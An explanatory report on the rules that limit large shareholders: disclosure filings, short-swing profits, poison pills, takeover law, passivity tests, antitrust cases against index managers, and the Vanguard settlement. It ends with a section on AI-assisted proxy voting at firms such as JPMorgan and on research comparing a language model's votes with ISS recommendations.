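This was the issue in *CSX v. TCI*. By 2007, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, had built up swaps on more than a tenth of the shares of CSX, an American railroad. TCI and another fund, 3G, then ran candidates for the board. CSX sued, arguing that the funds should have filed a Schedule 13D much earlier. In June 2008 a federal judge agreed, finding that TCI had used the swaps to avoid disclosure and so should be treated as the beneficial owner of the shares its banks held. He also found that the two funds had formed a group. But he didn't cancel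 their votes, and they won four board seats. In 2011 an appeals court sent the finding about the group back to the lower court. The appeals judges disagreed about whether the swaps made TCI a beneficial owner and left that question open.

In 2022 the SEC proposed treating investors as beneficial owners if they held certain cash-settled derivatives in order to influence control of a company. It dropped this proposal too and issued guidance instead. In July 2026 its staff stated that an ordinary cash-settled swap does not make the investor a beneficial owner. That changes if the investor uses the swap to direct the bank's votes or to arrange in advance to buy the shares the bank holds. The staff would then ask whether the investor knew, or recklessly ignored, that the swap would give a false impression of a purely financial interest.

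An investor can own 4.9% of the shares and hold swaps on another 10% without filing a Schedule 13D, as long as the investor has no understanding with the swap bank about the bank's shares. But the investor has only 4.9% of the votes until they buy those shares. An investor who does file a 13D has to disclose the swaps in it.

### Short-term profits above 10%

An investor with more than 10% of a company must give the company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months. The rule, Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, aims to stop insiders from trading on private information, but it applies even to a holder who had none. If the company doesn't sue for the money, any shareholder can sue on its behalf.

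Courts calculate the profit by matching the lowest purchase prices with the highest sale prices. Suppose a 12% holder buys a million shares at $70, sells a million at $60, buys a million at $50 and sells a million at $55, all within six months. The holder loses $5 million overall but owes the company $10 million, because the court matches the purchase at $50 with the sale at $60 and ignores the other pair, which shows a loss.

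The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that the purchase that first takes an investor above 10% doesn't count under the short-swing profit rule. Directors face the same rule whatever the size of their stake, and courts can extend it to a fund whose representative sits on the board.

This rule matters more to traders than to most investors, because to hold more than 10% of a company they have to give up making money by trading in and out of its shares. The rule also weakens the threat of exit, because a holder who has bought recently may lose the profit on a quick sale.

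### How a poison pill works

The most powerful barrier is a company's poison pill, formally called a shareholder rights plan. If any investor's stake passes a set limit, the pill gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares at a steep discount. The board can usually adopt a pill in a day without a shareholder vote, so a company with no pill can have one soon after a 13D filing appears.

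Suppose the limit is 15% and the investor reaches it with 15 million shares, worth $900 million. The holders of the other 85 million shares can then buy two new shares at $30 each for every share they own. If they all do, they pay the company $5.1 billion for 170 million new shares.

| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 million | 270 million |
| Investor's percentage | 15% | 5.6% |
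| Value of the company | $6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Value of each share | $60 | $41.11 |
| Value of the investor's stake | $900 million | $617 million |

The investor loses $283 million and nearly two thirds of their voting power. The other shareholders gain that money, so they have a strong incentive to exercise their rights.

Investors almost never trigger a pill, but in 2008 the software company Trilogy deliberately triggered the one at its competitor Selectica. Selectica's board gave the other shareholders one free share for each share they held, which cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7% to 3.3%.

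Under a poison pill, an investor can still ask other shareholders to replace the directors, and new directors can cancel the pill. An investor who wants to pass the pill's ownership limit therefore has to persuade the board or win an election.

A staggered board makes winning control much slower, because replacing a majority takes two annual meetings. In 2010 Air Products, an industrial gas company, won three seats on the staggered board of Airgas, a rival it was trying to buy. It raised its offer to $70 a share, but the new directors agreed with their colleagues that this was too low. In February 2011 a Delaware judge allowed the board to keep its poison pill, so Airgas's shareholders never got to decide on the offer themselves, and Air Products gave up. In 2015 another company agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share.

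### What the courts allow

Delaware's Supreme Court approved the poison pill in 1985 and, in another case that year, set the test that courts still use for takeover defenses. Directors must have reasonable grounds to believe the company faces a threat, and their response must be proportionate to it. A pill that made it impossible for a challenger to win a board election would fail this test.

The limits on poison pills became clearer in 2021, when Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down one at Williams, a pipeline company. Williams had adopted it in March 2020, after the pandemic and a collapse in oil prices had cut its share price by more than half. The pill took effect when an investor's stake reached 5%, far below the usual 10% to 20%. It also added together the stakes of investors who knowingly acted in parallel, even without an agreement. It could even link two investors who had never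 dealt with each other, if each had acted with the same third investor.

The directors weren't responding to any particular activist, and the judge, Kathaleen McCormick, ruled that a general worry about activism does not justify a pill. The directors also feared that someone might secretly build a large stake before having to disclose it. McCormick assumed this could be a real threat but found the pill far too broad a response, because it might have made shareholders afraid even to talk to one another. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling later that year.

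Courts have been more tolerant of higher limits. In 2014 a Delaware judge declined to block a pill at the auction house Sotheby's that limited activists to 10% and passive investors to 20%. A 5% limit can survive if it has a specific purpose. The courts upheld Selectica's limit of just under 5%, which was meant to protect valuable tax deductions for the company's past losses. A large change in ownership could have taken those deductions away.

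### State law and founders' votes

Delaware law adds another obstacle. An investor who reaches 15% ownership without the board's prior approval cannot merge with the company for three years. There are two main exceptions. The investor can merge sooner if the transaction that takes them past 15% also gives them at least 85% of the shares, not counting certain shares that insiders hold. They can also do so if the board and the holders of two thirds of the remaining shares later approve the merger. Companies can opt out of the law.

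The law mainly blocks a freeze-out merger. The investor can still buy shares, vote them and elect directors. The law is therefore a serious problem for a company that wants to absorb a rival, but a much smaller one for an investor who only wants influence.

Some other states restrict the investor's votes. In Indiana, an investor who passes 20%, a third or a majority of the votes cannot vote the newly bought shares unless the other shareholders agree. The US Supreme Court upheld this law in 1987. Companies can opt out of it too.

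These defenses matter little at a company whose founder holds a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. Mark Zuckerberg has such a majority at Meta, so he could outvote an investor who bought every share on the market.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, an investor whose stake reaches 30% of the votes must offer to buy everyone else's shares. The offer must include cash, at no less than the highest price the investor has paid in the past 12 months. An investor who already has between 30% and 50% must make the same offer after buying any more shares. The stakes of investors who act in concert are counted together.

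For the $6 billion company, a 30% stake costs $1.8 billion at the market price, but the buyer must also be ready to pay $4.2 billion for the remaining shares. An investor who wants working control without buying the whole company therefore usually stops just below 30%. European Union law requires a similar offer but lets each country choose the threshold, which is commonly 30%, as in France and Germany.

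The United States has no general rule of this kind. If the board doesn't resist, an investor can buy 51% of a company without offering to buy the other shareholders' shares, so the board is the main obstacle. British boards have much less power to resist, since they generally need shareholders' approval to adopt a defense once a bid is likely. A British buyer does, however, need enough money to buy out all the shareholders.

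Britain also requires disclosure at a lower threshold, normally 3% of the votes, and counts cash-settled swaps toward it. TCI could not have kept its position in CSX secret for long under these rules.

### Protected industries and foreign buyers

A few industries have limits of their own. Foreigners may hold no more than 25% of the votes in an American airline. An investor who wants 10% of a bank's voting shares generally has to notify a federal regulator first, which can block the purchase. A company that acquires 25% of a bank comes under Federal Reserve supervision and must largely stay out of non-financial business.

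Foreign investors also face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines deals that could give them control of an American business. It can also review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data if the investor gets a board seat or similar access. In March 2018 President Trump blocked a bid for the chipmaker Qualcomm by Broadcom, then based in Singapore, on national security grounds. He also disqualified Broadcom's nominees for Qualcomm's board, so Broadcom could not avoid the review through a proxy contest.

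### Fewer rights for small shareholders

Recent changes have mostly made it harder for small shareholders to influence a company. Under federal Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held $25,000 of shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years, can have a proposal included in the company's voting materials. A 2025 Texas law lets certain listed companies restrict proposals to shareholders who own $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes, have held them for six months, and ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Another 2025 Texas law lets companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for suing directors on the company's behalf.

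The federal rule on shareholder proposals, Rule 14a-8, may soon be repealed. On August 14, 2026, the SEC's staff stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A month later the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's own documents would then determine what shareholders can propose. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) describes the SEC's recent actions as part of a wider effort by the Trump administration to reduce shareholders' influence.

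The shareholder group As You Sow (2026) objects that repeal would end more than eight decades of federal protection for shareholders who raise concerns about corporate risks. The effect would depend partly on the states, which Bloomberg Government's *SEC Restraint on Shareholder Proposals to Stoke State Competition* (2025) predicts will compete more over corporate law as the SEC withdraws. In 2026 shareholders filed fewer proposals but went to federal court much more often to keep them on the ballot, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (2026).

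Shareholders who give the company enough notice could still raise proposals and nominate directors at the meeting, but they would have to pay for their own campaign to collect votes. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would also let companies use the proxies they receive to vote on more of these proposals, though each shareholder could opt out.

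An investor with a trading fortune would lose little from the Texas limits on shareholder proposals or from the repeal of Rule 14a-8. The Texas minimum stake of $1 million is less than 0.02% of a $6 billion company, and most shareholder proposals are only advisory. Such an investor can also afford a contest for board seats, which neither measure would prevent. If small shareholders raise fewer issues, large ones will have more say over which issues come to a vote.

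### One large stake or many small ones

Nearly all these barriers depend on the percentage of a single company that an investor owns. An investor could buy 20% of one $6 billion company for $1.2 billion, or 4.9% of each of 100 such companies for $29.4 billion.

| American rule or defense | 20% of one company | 4.9% of each of 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly holdings report | Usually applies | Usually applies |
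| Antitrust notice | Applies, unless an exemption covers it | May apply to each purchase |
| Schedule 13D or 13G | Applies | Does not apply |
| Recovery of short-term profits | Applies | Does not apply without a board seat |
| Poison pill | Can stop the purchase | Rarely matters |
| Delaware's three-year bar on mergers | Applies without the board's prior approval | Does not apply |

The second investor has put in more than 24 times as much money but faces fewer rules at each company. Dividing a larger stake among several funds would not avoid the additional rules, because anyone who directs all the funds' votes is the beneficial owner of all their shares.

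However, a 4.9% holder can seldom win a vote without other shareholders' support, so the rules on groups restrict this investor more than any threshold does. The investor can explain their views to every large shareholder in all 100 companies, but if they and another 4.9% holder agree on how to vote, the two become a group with 9.8% and have to disclose it.

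## When does the law stop treating a shareholder as passive?

Two investors who each own 8% of a company can face different rules, because several American laws depend on a shareholder's aims as well as the size of the stake. Investors count as passive if they only want the shares to gain value, but not if they want to replace the board. Most large shareholders are somewhere in between. For example, BlackRock's index-fund team met more than 2,000 companies in a year, all of which knew that BlackRock would vote on their directors.

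### Who can use the short form

According to the law firm Hunton, passive investors, exempt investors and certain institutions can file the short Schedule 13G instead of the long Schedule 13D. The institutions include banks, fund managers and others that hold the shares in the ordinary course of business. A passive investor can be anyone with less than 20% of the shares. Exempt investors can use the short form whatever they intend. An exempt investor might be a founder who owned the shares before the company went public.

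Institutions and passive investors must certify that they do not hold the shares with the purpose or the effect of "changing or influencing" control of the company. The word "effect" makes the test broad. Read literally, it might even cover a silent trader whose ability to sell deters a chief executive from making a bad acquisition. In practice, the SEC's staff look at what a shareholder says and does.

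An index manager that uses the short form can usually wait until mid-May to report passing 5% in early January, and doesn't have to describe any plans. It can also generally leave out its clients' shares when calculating whether it owns more than 10%, the level above which it would owe the company its short-term trading profits. Vanguard's median stake in S&P 500 companies was 9.7% in 2021, so without this exception it could face claims for those profits at almost half of them.

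A shareholder who stops being passive has five business days to file a Schedule 13D. From the change of purpose until ten days after the filing, they cannot vote the shares or buy more. An investor who decides a week before a meeting to press for change can therefore lose their vote at that meeting. The ban on buying would also be a problem for an index fund, which has to keep buying shares as savers' money comes in.

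### When a conversation becomes pressure

SEC staff guidance from 2016 generally let shareholders who filed the short form press companies about pay, governance and social issues if they were not seeking a change of control. The staff replaced it with stricter guidance on February 11, 2025. They now regard the short form as unavailable to a shareholder who calls on managers to sell the company, restructure it or accept directors other than the company's own candidates. On other subjects, a shareholder can normally explain a view and how it might affect their vote, but may lose the right to use the short form by pressing managers to make a specific change.

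A fund manager with 8% of a company's shares can tell the chair that it dislikes staggered boards and considers them when it votes, and still be treated as passive. If the manager adds that it will oppose the chair unless the company drops its staggered board, it is applying pressure and may lose that status. The line is hard to find because the threat can also be implicit, and a chair who hears only the first statement can probably guess the second. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement* lists other demands that a shareholder may not safely tie to its votes for directors, such as removing a poison pill, changing executive pay, or acting on an environmental, social or political issue.

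State Street used a similar threat in its campaign for women on boards, voting against directors at companies that ignored its request. Publishing a policy for every company is probably safer than privately making a demand of one board, but the 2025 guidance makes both riskier for a manager that wants to keep filing the short form.

Investors reacted quickly. Almazora reports that BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily held fewer meetings, and Gibson Dunn saw some institutions cancel meetings or attend only to listen. According to Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026), investors later adapted by sending agendas before meetings and giving disclaimers about their purpose.

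On September 2, 2026, the SEC's staff described three kinds of conversation that do not by themselves disqualify a shareholder from using the short form. A shareholder can discuss past or upcoming votes at a meeting the company requested. It can tell someone who is collecting votes, apparently including an activist, its views and how they could affect its own vote. It can also ask a company to clarify its public statements. Jenkins (2026), in *Corp Fin Issues New CFIs Addressing 13G Eligibility*, hopes this will encourage more open discussion. A lawyer quoted in Cooley's *Corp Fin Issues Three “Section 13G” CFIs Further Clarifying Shareholder Engagement Processes* calls the answers "confirmatory, not new guidance", and the limits from 2025 still apply.

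Gibson Dunn advises both companies and shareholders to record who asked for each meeting. A shareholder now risks its passive status less by answering a question than by raising the subject itself, which gives boards some control over what they hear.

### Climate Action 100+ and the Exxon vote

Five weeks later, the SEC published a report on the 2021 vote in which Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board. The report concerned Climate Action 100+, a coalition of pension funds and asset managers formed in 2017 to press large emitters of greenhouse gases. Members agreed to hold talks with companies on a list, and the coalition "flagged" votes it considered important. Hunter writes that the coalition changed its rules in April 2021 to allow flagging of director elections, and then flagged Exxon's.

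The SEC asked whether the coalition's members had become a group, which would have had to disclose its combined stake and its plans. In the SEC's view, members may show that they have an agreement if they vote alike after the coalition picks out an election and also try to influence each other's votes. BlackRock said when it joined that it would make its own voting decisions, but the SEC warned that such a statement counts only if the investor acts accordingly.

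The SEC's other warning applies even if the members do not form a group. Belonging to an organization that aims to influence control of a specific company, for instance by promoting rival directors, could count against a member that wants to keep using the short form.

The SEC found no violations and brought no charges, though an SEC official told the *Financial Times* that the investors "came very close to not being passive". By then the vote was more than five years old, past the usual time limit for civil penalties. The votes of the three big index managers are poor evidence of a pact. BlackRock and State Street belonged to the coalition, but Vanguard, which never joined, backed as many of Engine No. 1's candidates as State Street did. The evidence may be stronger against some of the pension funds, which according to Almazora pushed the asset managers to take tougher positions.

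The report is guidance about future conduct. Prentice and Kerber (2026) write in *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* that the SEC wants large shareholders to understand their obligations before the 2027 voting season. Hunter expects these shareholders to be more guarded even in meetings that companies request, despite what the staff wrote in September.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to examine whether proxy advisers such as ISS can cause their clients to form a group. If they can, hundreds of investors who have never spoken to one another might have to count their stakes together because they bought the same advice. The SEC's reasoning about Climate Action 100+ would not support that result without evidence that the clients had agreed to follow the advice together.

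### Shares bought "solely for investment"

Antitrust law has its own tests of purpose, which can matter well before an investor reaches 5%. An investor must generally notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait 30 days before buying voting shares that would bring its holding in one company above a set amount, about $134 million in 2026. That is 2.2% of a company worth $6 billion. The investor must also tell the company, so it can't keep building its stake in secret.

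A buyer who will hold no more than 10% doesn't have to give notice if the purchase is "solely for the purpose of investment". The buyer may vote the shares but must have no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. Since 1978 the Federal Trade Commission has listed conduct that may be inconsistent with an investment purpose, such as nominating a director, soliciting proxies, proposing something that requires a shareholder vote, or competing with the company.

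The antitrust standard is stricter than the one for Schedule 13G. An investor who tries to influence managers on a particular subject may still qualify for Schedule 13G even if it has to give antitrust notice, as the SEC's staff confirmed in 2025.

The hedge fund ValueAct relied on the exemption when it bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes without notifying the agencies. Halliburton had agreed in November 2014 to buy Baker Hughes, its rival in oilfield services. The Justice Department sued ValueAct in 2016, alleging that the fund had planned from the start to help the merger succeed, and to influence the companies' strategies if it failed. ValueAct's managers had told their investors that they would be strong advocates for the deal, and they met repeatedly with executives at both companies.

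ValueAct paid $11 million to settle, less than half a percent of what it had spent on the shares. It also agreed not to use the exemption if it was considering influencing certain company decisions, including those on prices and output. The companies had already abandoned the merger because the Justice Department opposed it. ValueAct's offense was failing to give notice, so the department did not need to show that the share purchases had harmed competition.

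Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids anyone to acquire shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It sets no minimum stake, and a court can act long after the purchase. In 1957, the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought about forty years earlier.

Section 7 exempts investors who buy shares only as an investment, but they lose the exemption if they use the shares, "by voting or otherwise", to try to reduce competition. Suppose an investor owns 20% of each of two rival airlines. The exemption may well protect the investor if the airlines compete less simply because their managers know who owns them, but not if the investor asks both airlines to cut flights.

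### The coal case against the three index managers

In November 2024, eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that the three had used their shares in coal producers to cut coal output. As in the airline example, lower output can raise prices, which here would hurt the power plants that burn coal and the households that buy their electricity. The complaint covered nine producers and put the managers' combined stakes in them at roughly 8% to 34%. The managers together held about 30% of Peabody Energy and 34% of Arch Resources, two of the largest producers.

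The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarizes the claims. The states alleged under Section 7 that each manager had used its shares to reduce competition, a claim that does not require an agreement between them. They also alleged that the three had agreed to act together, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. As evidence, they cited the managers' membership in climate coalitions, public promises to use their shareholdings to cut emissions, and votes against coal companies' directors. They also accused BlackRock of misleading savers by using the shares in its ordinary funds to pursue climate goals. They sought damages, penalties, and an order making the managers sell shares if that was needed to stop the conduct.

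All three managers denied breaking the law and asked the court to dismiss the case. BlackRock called it baseless to suggest that it had invested in companies to harm them. That reply misses part of the states' theory, because producers that all cut output together can earn more. But index managers also hold shares in the power companies and manufacturers that would pay more for coal, which is a problem for the theory.

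In May 2025, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a joint statement supporting the states' reading of the law. They argued that the exemption for investors does not protect a shareholder who uses shares to reduce an industry's output, and that a climate goal is no defense, but they distinguished this conduct from ordinary passive investing.

Judge Jeremy Kernodle largely sided with the states on August 1, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). He dismissed some state-law claims but let both federal antitrust claims proceed, along with several consumer protection claims against BlackRock. At this stage, a judge must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true. On that assumption, Kernodle found "dozens of specific examples" of the managers using their shares to press coal companies, and held that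 the managers did not qualify for the exemption.

His reasoning about an agreement is easier to dispute. He pointed to the managers' similar conduct, such as joining a climate coalition around the same time, and to what he called their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change". But a shared belief can lead investors to act alike without any agreement between them. The SEC later investigated similar conduct for about a year and found no violation, although it was applying a different law to a different company.

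The states describe a fall in coal output between 2019 and 2022, and they will also have to prove that the managers caused it. Cheap natural gas was already displacing coal, and the pandemic cut demand for electricity in 2020.

Vanguard settled its part of the case in February 2026. BlackRock and State Street answered the states' latest complaint on March 6, then asked the judge to decide part of the case in their favor on the written filings alone. The states opposed that request on April 13, 2026. At that point, the case against both managers was still open, and the court had not ruled on whether the allegations were true.

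### What Vanguard promised

Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million and admitted nothing. The Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) gives the full text, which works as a practical list of the ways a shareholder can influence a company. Its "passivity commitments" begin with a general duty to vote and hold meetings only to seek the best long-term returns for investors in each fund. Vanguard then accepted these restrictions:

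- It will not direct or try to direct a company's strategy or operations, or urge any company to take a particular step to cut carbon emissions.
- It will not nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals.
- It will not solicit proxies or help anyone else to do so.
- It will publish its votes at least four times a year.
- It will not sell shares, or threaten to, as a way of getting a company to do something.
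- It will leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, and stay out of organizations that advocate specific emissions targets or require climate commitments from their members.
- Before or at the start of each meeting, it will tell the company that its funds have "no intent to influence company strategy or operations". It must add that its support for directors does not depend on anything the two sides discuss, and that it cannot reveal how it intends to vote.

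Some of these promises restrict Vanguard very little. The big index managers did not nominate directors or submit proposals anyway, and an index fund cannot credibly threaten to sell shares that it has to hold. The notice before meetings is a bigger concession, because Vanguard now has to tell directors that nothing they discuss is a condition of its support. Much of a large shareholder's influence in private talks comes from the chance that it will vote against the directors it is meeting.

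The table compares the settlement with the two federal tests of purpose. The entries for the antitrust exemption are approximate because that exemption depends on what the investor intended when buying.

| What the shareholder does | Schedule 13G | Antitrust notice exemption | Vanguard's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes against a director | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Explains a past vote when the company asks | Allowed | Usually allowed | Allowed |
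| Says how it may vote at the next meeting | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Not allowed |
| Makes its vote for a director depend on a change | May lose the short form | May lose the exemption | Must disclaim any such condition |
| Presses for a new business strategy | May lose the short form | Likely to lose the exemption | Not allowed |
| Nominates a rival director | Loses the short form | Likely to lose the exemption | Not allowed |

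Vanguard keeps most of its power because it can still vote its shares. It can vote against directors, support other shareholders' proposals, and back an activist's candidates in a proxy contest, where a stake of nearly 10% may decide the result. It can also talk to boards about governance, how they oversee the business, and the disclosure of material risks. The commitments do not cover its funds based abroad, funds run by outside managers, or shares in foreign companies.

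They expire after five years, in early 2031. Under a separate promise, Vanguard must try by June 2027 to offer a choice of voting policy to investors in funds holding at least half of the American shares covered by the settlement, and must keep offering a choice until June 2032. One option must be to vote as the company's managers recommend.

Vanguard also agreed to give the states documents about its coal votes and its dealings with climate coalitions, and to make up to three current or former employees available for questioning. The states can use this evidence against BlackRock and State Street.

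### A check on power or pressure on speech?

Supporters see these actions as a needed check on managers who vote shares bought with other people's money. *Climate Control*, an interim report from a Republican-led committee of the House of Representatives, describes Climate Action 100+ and its allies as a "climate cartel". The committee had collected more than 2.5 million pages of documents. Supporters argue that managers should keep the privileges of passive investors only if they stay passive, and that antitrust law applies to investors who own shares in competing companies even when they act for a good cause.

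Critics see political pressure on what investors may say. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) places the SEC's report in a broader campaign against climate activism by shareholders. *Shareholder Voting in an Era of Constraint* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) argues that several overlapping changes have made it harder for institutions to use their votes on climate risk. The attorneys general who brought the coal case are Republicans, as were both of the SEC's remaining commissioners when it published its report.

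The rules about conduct are easier to defend than the way officials have used them. The tests for Schedule 13G would apply equally to a manager that pressed companies to drill more oil, and one can sensibly argue that anyone who threatens directors should have to disclose their plans. But parts of the Vanguard settlement restrict only one side of a political dispute. They bar Vanguard from joining an organization that advocates emissions targets but not one that campaigns against them. A state would have had no reason to draw that distinction if it were worried only about concentrated power.

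The cartel description also fits poorly with the committee's own finding, reported by Almazora, that BlackRock and State Street had been wary of joining the coalition, partly because of antitrust law. By 2026 BlackRock's index-fund team was supporting almost no shareholder proposals on environmental or social issues, so the SEC's October warning targeted a kind of pressure that had already largely disappeared.

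These limits constrain someone investing a trading fortune much less than they constrain an index manager. An index manager holds more than 5% of hundreds of companies and would have to file and update a Schedule 13D for each one if it stopped being passive. An individual with one or two large stakes can file a Schedule 13D, give antitrust notice, and then openly demand a new strategy or nominate directors. If the limits lead the largest managers to say less to companies, more of the criticism boards hear will come from shareholders who can more easily give up passive status.

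## Can an AI system hold and vote shares today?

An AI system cannot own shares in its own name, because American law does not treat it as a person. But a person, company or fund can own shares and leave the voting to software. Many investors already vote according to a policy that another company wrote, so handing votes to AI is a smaller step than it may seem.

### The firms that advise on votes

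A large investor may have to vote on tens of thousands of proposals a year. Many large investors pay a proxy adviser for research on each company's ballot, a recommendation on every item, and software that sends in the votes. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, had about 97% of this market by 2024, according to Banking Dive. *Proxy Advisors* (2026) notes that both have foreign owners. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse owns ISS, and the Canadian private equity firm Peloton Capital Management owns Glass Lewis.

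Many clients use the adviser's recommendation as their default, so it becomes their vote unless someone changes it. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, criticized this practice in a speech reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026). He thinks many managers vote this way because it seems safer than not voting and overriding a default takes effort.

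Votes follow ISS's recommendations closely. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) found that at S&P 500 meetings in the first half of 2026, pay plans that ISS opposed got 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, up from 26 points in 2025. They conclude that ISS's influence has not waned. But ISS and investors may dislike the same plans for the same reasons. ISS also opposed fewer plans in 2026, and if those were the worst ones, the gap could have widened even as its influence fell.

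*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) compared nearly identical companies on either side of a cutoff that made the proxy adviser ISS much more likely to oppose a pay plan. ISS's opposition cut shareholder support by about 25 percentage points, in line with the figure that BlackRock's Barbara Novick cited.

A proxy adviser with no political aims can still give slanted recommendations. In the model in *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), funds that market themselves as socially responsible use their voting records as advertising, so getting advice that suits them matters more to them than it does to other clients. A profit-maximizing adviser therefore slants its recommendations toward those funds' preferences.

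### The 2025 executive order and the disputes that followed

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*. In it, he accused the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis of using their power to promote political agendas, for example by backing proposals for racial equity audits and large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

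The order itself changed no rules. It directed the SEC to consider requiring advisers to register and disclose more, the Federal Trade Commission to look for deception and unfair competition, and the Department of Labor to tighten the duties of those who advise retirement plans on voting.

Courts have limited the regulation of proxy advisers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that voting advice is not "solicitation", which invalidated an SEC rule requiring advisers to disclose more, according to Cahill's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates SEC's Proxy Advisor Disclosure Rule* (2025). A month later a federal judge temporarily blocked a Texas law that imposed disclosure duties, as Gibson Dunn's *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025) reports. In June 2026 another judge blocked an Indiana law that applied when an adviser recommended voting against management, finding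 that it "places a thumb on the scale" for management, according to Climate Case Chart's *Institutional Shareholder Services Inc. v. Rokita*.

The SEC and ISS are also fighting over client records. In March 2026 the SEC's examiners asked ISS for data on its recommendations and votes. ISS did not hand over everything, and on September 4 the SEC (2026) asked a court to enforce a subpoena. The SEC said it had not concluded that anyone broke the law. In *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026), ISS STOXX objects that the demand covers millions of lines of data on its clients' votes. Insurance Journal's *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* (2026) quotes a spokesman arguing that complying could expose clients to retaliation for how they voted.

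ISS changed its advice anyway in November 2025, when it stopped recommending by default that shareholders support requests for climate and diversity disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Proxy Advisor ISS Retreats From Blanket ESG Voting Policy* (2025). By Carter and colleagues' count, it backed 13% of proposals on social issues in 2026, down from 46% in 2024.

### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

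In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business told clients that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies and rely instead on Proxy IQ, an AI tool built in-house. The business manages about $4.3 trillion, of which roughly $1.3 trillion is in shares.

Proxy IQ covers more than 3,000 annual meetings a year. J.P. Morgan Asset Management uses AI to assess company filings, collect data and summarize research, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proxy IQ also gives recommendations to portfolio managers.

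People still make the main decisions, at least formally. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), a committee of senior staff approves the guidelines every year. Some guidelines dictate a vote, which staff can override if they record their reasons. Others, such as those on executive pay, mergers and contested elections, require a judgment about each company. An administrator decides which of these votes to send to the portfolio managers who own the shares. Those managers can disagree with each other and split the firm's vote, as they did on 2,198 proposals in 2025.

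How much these people decide depends on how closely they check the tool's work. JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide in 2025 and had 31 stewardship specialists, which works out to more than 3,200 proposals per specialist. Portfolio managers and analysts share the work, but nobody can study that many ballots closely. If the AI summary leaves out an awkward fact, the person approving the vote may never learn about it.

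In the client memo, which Banking Dive quotes, JPMorgan described itself as the first major investment firm to "fully eliminate any reliance" on outside advisers for American votes. But under its guidelines, an outside service still transmits the votes, decides some of them when JPMorgan has a conflict of interest, and may vote shares that only certain index portfolios hold.

### Other investors and the SEC

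The same month, Wells Fargo (2026) announced an in-house voting system built on software from Broadridge. The company described a "custom policy engine" in the announcement and did not mention AI, though commentators often group the system with Proxy IQ. Software can apply a rule such as "oppose any director who missed a quarter of the meetings" without a language model.

Software has been choosing shares for much longer than it has been deciding how to vote them. A fund with the ticker AIEQ, which used IBM's Watson system to help pick American shares, began trading in 2017, and many hedge funds trade on signals from their own models. Daly observed that many managers of such funds consider voting irrelevant to their strategy but vote anyway, often by a proxy adviser's default settings. When they use those defaults, a program picks the shares, the adviser's policy determines the votes, and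 the fund's staff may not consider any trade or vote individually.

Daly was enthusiastic about AI. He described an agent that could compare hundreds of ballots with a manager's stated values and produce recommendations almost for free. He also wanted people to review its output, so that AI "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". He was speaking for himself, not the SEC, and a speech doesn't create a rule. The manager owes its clients the same duties whether it relies on ISS or a language model.

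### How language models vote on real ballots

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can do a proxy adviser's job. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave a version of Meta's Llama model the text of real shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021 and each side's arguments. The model's choice of "for" or "against" matched ISS's recommendation 71.7% of the time. When they also gave it ISS's published guidelines, agreement rose to 75%.

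The model agreed with ISS least often where ISS's guidelines call for a case-by-case judgment. Such guidelines rose from less than 15% of ISS's guidelines for shareholder proposals early in the period to nearly 45% in 2021. ISS was more likely to side with management against the model when a company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant, so some disagreements may reflect successful lobbying of ISS rather than errors by the model. The model's choices also helped predict how shareholders voted, even after Lee and Souther accounted for ISS's recommendation. But the votes were all several years old, so the model may have seen some of the results in its training data.

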